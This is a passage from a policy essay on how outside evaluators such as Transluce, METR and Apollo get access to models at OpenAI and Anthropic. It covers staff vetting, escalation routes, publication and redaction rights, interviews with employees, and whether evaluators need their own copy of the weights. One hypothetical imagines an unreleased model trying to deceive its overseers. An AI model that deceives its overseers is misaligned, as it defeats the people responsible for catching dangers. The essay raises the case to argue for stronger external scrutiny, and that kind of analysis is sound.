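Vetting also gives a developer a way to reject its critics. OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who works on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These grounds are legitimate, since someone who owns shares in a rival, for example, has an obvious conflict. But a company could also stretch "conflict of interest" to cover a former employee who resigned in protest, who may know better than anyone where to look for problems.

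An applicant denied a federal clearance generally receives written reasons and can appeal. Evaluators could ask for the same, with the appeal going to someone outside the developer. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. If it also published how many staff OpenAI rejected and why, without naming anyone, outsiders might notice a pattern.

### When a developer will not disclose a danger

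If Snowden had complained internally about the phone records programme, his complaint would have gone to people who already knew about the programme and thought it lawful. An evaluator may face the same difficulty if they find a danger that the developer has already decided to accept.

Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. This gives Transluce a clearer route than Snowden had as a contractor, and the route ends with people who do not manage the project. But the committee is still part of the organisation under examination.

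If Transluce found an unreleased model trying to deceive its overseers, it could tell OpenAI and the committee, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about internal-only models. If the committee did nothing, Transluce would have to keep quiet or break the agreement. The restriction is especially serious because, as Apollo argued, some of the worst risks may arise while companies use models internally, long before release.

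METR has more freedom at Anthropic. It can publish its findings on risks without the company's approval, and it can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rights let an evaluator warn the public without releasing secret documents, which removes much of the excuse for taking any. They do not permit an evaluator to take far more than the public needs to see, as Snowden did.

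Publication terms have improved. METR previously had to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes pilot agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve that report. However, at least one existing contract, seen by Reuters, still bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

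Some redactions protect the public. If an evaluator finds that a model can help design a pathogen, publishing the full exchange could help somebody do it. Delaying publication to allow time for repairs makes sense for the same reason, provided that there is a deadline. But a trade secret may also be evidence of a risk. Having an outsider read the unredacted version helps a little. In its review of a February 2026 risk report, METR considered five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Readers therefore knew that someone outside the company had checked the passages they could not see.

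Access to employees may matter as much as the right to publish. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but it can talk only to those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

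Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumour, and Apollo can still report a refusal, so the rule doesn't silence it altogether. The limit on conversations is harder to defend, because colleagues often have the most useful warnings, as Teixeira's did, and a worried engineer is unlikely to speak to an evaluator who must first notify the engineer's employer. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would deal with this problem at little risk to the model weights.

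### Where the two sides differ

The disagreement about access narrows once both sides distinguish studying a model's weights from possessing them. Researchers have some good reasons to want a copy. They may doubt that the developer's interface connects them to the right model, want to try a method it does not support, or need to repeat an experiment years later. A developer can meet most of these needs by adding functions, keeping old versions available, and letting evaluators check the interface on site.

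Technical methods may eventually make the interface easier to trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, let one party prove that it ran a particular computation without revealing the secret data it used. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. Until then, an evaluator without a copy of the model has to trust the developer to some extent. This is a real drawback, but a flawed interface can be repaired, unlike a leak, which is permanent. The case for giving evaluators their own copy is therefore weak when they are testing the most dangerous closed models.

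Who should control publication is a harder question, because a developer has both legitimate secrets and a motive to hide bad news. The three cases give a reason to let someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions, since an organisation under criticism is a poor judge of what the public should know. They don't show how often a developer would abuse a right to redact.

The sides also disagree about who should examine the companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the banks. But bank examiners usually have legal powers to demand records, while METR has only the access Anthropic agreed to give it. Critics who compare these evaluators to accountants paid by the firms they audit want government regulation instead. Government examiners could compel answers, as the investigators of Snowden's and Teixeira's employers did, and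 a developer could not turn them away for being critical. But if the government required them to hold clearances, it would exclude most foreign researchers and might not find enough people who understand the models.
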